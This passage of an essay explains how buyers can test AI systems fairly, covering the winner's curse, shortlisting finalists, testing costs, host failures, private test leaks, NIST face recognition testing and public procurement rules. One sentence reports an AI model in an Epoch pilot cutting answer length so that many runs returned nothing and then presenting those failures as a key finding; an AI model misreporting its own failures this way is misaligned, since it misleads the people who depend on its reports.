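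A second, fresh test of the winner does the same without any assumption about how much systems vary. Medical researchers call this a drop-the-losers design, in which they compare several treatments and then give the best one to new patients. *On Estimating the Selected Treatment Mean under a Two-Stage Adaptive Design* (2023) explains that the new patients are necessary because, in many cases, no formula applied to the first stage alone gives an unbiased estimate of the chosen treatment's effect. The second stage alone gives a valid estimate, but *Black-box Selective Inference via Bootstrapping* (2022) points out that using both stages and adjusting for the selection is more efficient.

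In the ten-vendor example, the shrunken result of the first test has a typical error of 1.8 points, and the result of a second test of 400 tasks has a typical error of 2.0 points. Combining the two results reduces the typical error to 1.3 points. An acceptance test in the contract can serve as the second test.

A buyer with only 400 tasks should usually use all of them to choose a system. Setting aside half for a second test would reduce the gain from the test alone from 5.5 points to 5.0, and shrinkage can provide the same kind of estimate without extra tasks. The second test is more useful when the buyer has to decide whether to buy anything at all, or how much to pay.

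Fresh tasks don't help if the same bias affects both tests. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examines this problem in policies such as assigning refugees to cities. Researchers often choose a policy using a model that predicts unobserved outcomes, then estimate the policy's benefit with the same kind of model. Choosing on one half of the data and evaluating on the other removes the winner's curse, but only if the predictions are unbiased. In a simulation where no assignment of refugees could beat a random one, the usual methods produced estimated employment gains of around 60%.

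An AI buyer faces a similar danger when a language model grades the answers. If the grader gives higher scores to one vendor's writing style, that vendor will have the same advantage on every new set of tasks. Having people grade a sample of the answers is a better check than running the same grader again.

### Testing only the finalists

Most buyers can't test ten systems, so they often shortlist vendors by reported score and test only those. If the buyer uses 400 tasks and still counts the reported scores, testing the top two raises the buyer's gain from 4.1 points to 5.0. Testing three raises it to 5.3, and testing five to 5.5, close to the 5.6 from testing all ten.

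Testing only the finalists also makes good use of a fixed number of runs. With 1,200 runs, a buyer can test three finalists on 400 tasks each, for a gain of 5.3 points, or all ten vendors on 120 tasks each, for a gain of 5.0. Testing fewer systems on the same tasks saves on running and grading, but not on writing the tasks.

If a buyer tests only a shortlist chosen on reported scores, vendors can still get onto the list by overstating theirs. An average vendor that adds 6 points to its score raises its chance of reaching a shortlist of three from 30% to about 65%. Testing then removes the extra points, so its chance of winning the sale rises only from 10% to about 15%, compared with 34% if the buyer went by reported scores alone. The buyer can also miss the best system, which fails to make a shortlist of three about one time in four.

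Testing the finalists helps most when a few vendors overstate their scores by a lot. In the earlier example, where each vendor had a 5% chance of gaining 25 points from leaked answers, choosing the best of ten reported scores gained the buyer only 2.6 points. Testing the top three on fresh tasks and choosing by those results alone would gain 5.1. A vendor with leaked answers still takes a place on the shortlist, but it rarely wins the fresh test.

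Buyers can narrow this route further by shortlisting on something other than vendors' own claims. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes ranking models separately for each area of a bank's business and using the rankings as a first filter. A bank might find that a model does well on IT management but badly on regulation and compliance, and pay for tests only in the weak area. The rankings differ substantially between areas, so a single overall ranking could leave out the model the bank needs. But the filter doesn't remove contamination if vendors have trained on the benchmarks behind it.

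### When a test is worth its cost

A test is worth running if

V × (gain with the test − gain without it) > cost of the test

where V is the value to the buyer of one point of true performance over the life of the contract. In the ten-vendor example, testing every system on 400 tasks adds 1.5 points. At the $10,000 per point used earlier, that is worth $15,000.

Writing good tasks can cost more than that. The rebuilt arithmetic test GSM1k cost about $150 per usable problem, so 400 tasks would cost $60,000 at that price. A company would have to value each point at $40,000 to break even on a test that size. At the same value per point, a 100-task test would leave it about $18,000 ahead, because the first tasks contribute most of the gain. Building tasks from past work with known outcomes, such as resolved support requests, can be much cheaper.

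Testing also helps more when vendors differ more in how much they overstate their scores. If σ_b is 1.6 points, as in Epoch AI's comparison on graduate-level science, testing on the same 400 tasks adds 0.5 points. If σ_b is 11 points, as the larger set of matched scores implies, it adds 3.4. A buyer should therefore test agents and unfamiliar vendors before well-known models on simple question-and-answer work.

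With two finalists, the rule depends on how close they are. The test has value only because it might reverse the choice. If d is the expected true lead of the favorite after discounting, and s is the standard deviation of the change the test is likely to make to that lead, the expected gain is

s[φ(d/s) − (d/s)Φ(−d/s)]

where φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the share below x. Under the example's assumptions, s is 3.5 points for a test of 400 tasks.

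| Lead in reported scores | Expected true lead | Gain from testing both finalists | Value at $10,000 per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.4 | $14,000 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 0.8 | $8,300 |
| 6 | 2.7 | 0.5 | $4,500 |
| 9 | 4.0 | 0.2 | $2,200 |

These figures leave out the chance that the test shows neither system to be good enough, which adds to its value.

Running the test can be expensive too. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) gives the example of a suite with 200 kinds of task, 1,000 questions for each and five repetitions, which needs a million calls to test one model. It proposes checking during the test whether there is enough evidence to stop. This is sensible if the stopping rule is fixed in advance, but a buyer who stops whenever the favorite happens to be ahead is selecting for luck again.

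Another way to save money is to grade only the most informative answers. In *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations*, Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues (2025) compare the candidates' answers with one another and use the similarities to choose which questions people should grade. For instance, a question that every model answers the same way can't show which model is better. Across 23 datasets, the method cut the grading needed to find the best model by up to 81.8% compared with the strongest alternative. *Which LLM to pick?* (2026) extends the idea to tasks that arrive one at a time, as they would in a company's trial.

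Testing models on questions chosen because they separate the models works better for picking one than for predicting its performance. Those questions are not a random sample of the buyer's work, so the winner's raw score on them doesn't estimate how well it will do that work. A buyer who needs that estimate can also test the winner on a random sample of the work.

### A rerun, new tasks or the buyer's own work

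An independent tester can rerun the vendor's benchmark, write new tasks of the same kind, or test the system on the buyer's own work, and each method corrects different errors.

| Source of error | Neutral rerun of the benchmark | New tasks of the same kind | Buyer's own work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable settings, a special version or the best of many runs | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| Leaked answers and tuning to particular questions | Remains | Removed | Removed |
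| Luck in the benchmark's choice of tasks | Remains | New luck instead | New luck instead |
| Differences between the benchmark and the buyer's work | Remains | Remains | Removed |

Rerunning an existing test takes the least work because the tasks already exist, but it can reproduce a badly inflated score. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues describe an early check of GPT-4 on programming problems from the contest site Codeforces. The model solved all ten older problems and none of the ten recent ones. A careful rerun of the older problems would have confirmed the perfect score.

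Suppose half the variance of overstatement in the ten-vendor example comes from settings and half from leaks and tuning. Choosing on a neutral rerun would then gain 4.7 points, compared with 4.1 from choosing on the vendors' reports and 5.5 from choosing on 400 new tasks. Once the buyer has the rerun, the reports add no useful information, because they contain the same leaks and luck plus the effect of the vendor's settings.

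New tasks of the same kind accurately compare systems' true performance as the benchmark defines it, which may not be what the buyer cares about. Suppose performance on the buyer's own work varies between systems as much as true performance on the benchmark does, and the two have a correlation of 0.7. Choosing a system on 400 new benchmark tasks would then improve the buyer's own results by 3.9 points. Choosing on about 65 tasks drawn from the buyer's own work would improve them as much, and choosing on 400 would improve them by 5.5 points.

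### What happened when Epoch AI tested its own work

Epoch AI has tested AI models on its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks from the organization's regular work, including designing graphics, building interactive data tools and planning research. Each model got its own workspace, a Google account and roughly the information a new employee would have. It had one attempt per task and no human help.

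In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met an average of 65% of a list of requirements that would also apply to an employee's work. Epoch AI would still have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it, so the score doesn't mean that the models finished two-thirds of the job. In one pilot experiment, Astra limited answer length so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was studying.

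Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports on a later round of testing with six newer models. None met the standard for employees, not even the two that lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single number. A top place on that index therefore didn't guarantee acceptable work, even at the organization that publishes it.

A test of 11 tasks can't reliably rank systems that perform similarly. If the gap between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average gap has a standard error of about 7.5 points. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which tied in October, could therefore still differ by 10 points in true performance on such work.

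The best model to buy also depends on the kind of work. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as law, finance and chip design, but found it bad at software engineering. An earlier version, GPT-6 Astra, had a similar weakness that its overall score on the Epoch Capabilities Index did not show. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that it scored 166 on the index to Fable 5.1's 164, but that Fable led by 167 to 164 on software engineering alone. The overall score, though calculated by an independent group, would have misled a buyer who needed a programming assistant.

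Epoch AI also removed a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually does it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Dropping solved tasks keeps a test of AI progress difficult, but a purchasing test should include them because routine work that a system can already do is a large part of what the buyer is paying for.

### How independent tests go wrong

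Independent testers also make errors, and some affect one vendor much more than another. A tester usually reaches a model through a host, a company that runs the model on its servers and charges for access. Epoch AI ran several open models through many hosts and found that the same model's score on GPQA Diamond depended on the host. Some hosts refused requests because of traffic limits. Others returned empty answers or cut answers off early, sometimes because their real length limit was lower than advertised. One host never received the setting for how long the model should reason, so the setting's three levels all gave the same performance.

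Failures like these can only lower a score. If 5% of requests fail and the tester counts them as wrong answers, a system that would otherwise score 80% will score 76%. That 4-point error is as large as the typical difference in quality between vendors in the ten-vendor example. The error also tends to affect the newest systems. Epoch AI found that hosts handled a recent model noticeably worse than an established one. A retest in the first days after a launch may therefore make a vendor's honestly reported score look overstated.

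Testers can repeat failed requests and check that they can reproduce a known score before they trust a new one. In its experiment, Epoch AI counted requests that still failed after three retries as wrong because it was comparing hosts, but it normally clears such errors before publishing results. A company that will use the same host should also count these failures as wrong, since its staff will encounter them too.

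Private tests can also leak. Truong and colleagues point out that a tester has to send a commercial AI system every question in full, whereas a person who takes an exam remembers only some of it. The company can store the questions, and they may later enter its training data. Using another company's servers avoids sending the questions to the vendor, and Epoch AI notes that outside hosts often offer better data security. But many of the faults occur on those hosts, so a tester may have to choose between security and accuracy.

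A private test becomes less reliable with repeated use. Truong and colleagues recommend rotating the questions, generating new ones and limiting how often any system is tested on them. Scale AI excludes models from its private SEAL leaderboards if they may have been exposed to the questions. For a single purchase, the simplest protection is to send the tasks to all finalists at about the same time and not reuse them for the next version.

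The tester may also have an interest in the result. Scale AI sells training data to AI developers and ranks their models. Truong and colleagues warn that even if Scale AI treats every model fairly, the data it sells may resemble its test questions, which would give its customers an advantage. Outsiders can't check this while the questions are secret. Evaluators generally face this problem when the companies they rank also buy consulting or access from them. Smaller ties are common too. For example, OpenRouter, which resells access to many hosts, paid for the model use in Epoch AI's comparison of hosts, although Epoch AI kept editorial control.

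Truong and colleagues propose keeping the questions, answers and scoring thresholds private while publishing what the test measures, how it works and the evidence that it is valid. Critics prefer to publish everything and continually replace old questions, because secrecy favors whoever has inside access. The first approach is easier to defend for a buyer testing finalists, because vendors need to know what kind of work the test covers to offer the right product, but they don't need to see the tasks.

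Buyers may gain further by not announcing how much each part counts. Truong and colleagues describe economic research by Ederer and colleagues on rewarding performance in several areas. People who don't know which of two sets of weights will decide their reward have to spread their effort across the areas instead of concentrating on one. Keeping the weights secret can work better than any announced formula if these people know their own strengths better than the evaluator does and dislike risk. Public agencies usually have to publish their award criteria, so private buyers can use this approach more freely.

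Even a well-run independent test can use a poor benchmark. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch AI had recently reviewed eight benchmarks, approving one and judging three flawed. It could not reach a verdict on the other four because too little information about them had been published. A buyer should therefore check the quality of a benchmark before commissioning a rerun.

### Face recognition

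The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has long run an independent test that buyers use, the Face Recognition Vendor Test, which already used secret images in 2006. Any vendor can submit an algorithm. NIST tests all of them on the same images under the same conditions, often keeps the images secret afterward, and publishes detailed results.

NIST's face recognition tests use measures simple enough for a buyer to use, including how often a system wrongly matches two different people and how often it fails to match two pictures of the same person. NIST runs separate tests for confirming a claimed identity, searching a large collection of faces and recognizing people in masks. Its reports also analyze errors and differences between demographic groups. Truong and colleagues write that governments and the biometrics industry use the results widely, partly because NIST has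 no commercial stake in them.

NIST removes vendors' control over settings and makes it very hard to train on the test. The best of many entries will still owe some of its score to luck, though large sets of images keep that effect small. The results are based on NIST's images and may not hold for a particular airport's cameras, so a buyer with unusual lighting or equipment also needs its own trial.

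This kind of testing is harder to do with language models, partly because their work is harder to grade. Whether two photographs show the same person has a definite answer, but whether a legal memo or a software design is good rarely does. NIST also receives the algorithm, so it doesn't have to send its test images to the vendor, whereas the developers of most leading language models provide access only through servers. A buyer can come close to NIST's arrangement by running an open-weight model on its own computers.

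### Rules for public buyers

In memorandum M-25-22, issued in April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to test proposed AI systems where practicable before choosing one, and to write contracts that let them keep monitoring performance. An agency that follows this advice will test at least its finalists. But the memorandum doesn't set a minimum number of tasks, and an agency that tests on only 50 could easily pick a worse system than it would have picked using the reported scores.

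A second memorandum, M-26-04 of December 2025, covers purchases of large language models and asks agencies to obtain vendor documents such as a model card, which summarizes how a model works and performs. This gives buyers more information, but the vendor still writes it. The UK government's *Guidelines for AI procurement*, first published in 2020, are non-binding advice to public bodies.

The European Union's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to state each system's accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use once its requirements for these systems apply. For most of these systems, the provider will assess its own compliance, so the stated accuracy will still be vendor-reported. The risk of a penalty for misstating it should discourage deliberate exaggeration, but favorable settings and lucky test sets can still raise a figure that the provider sincerely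 believes.
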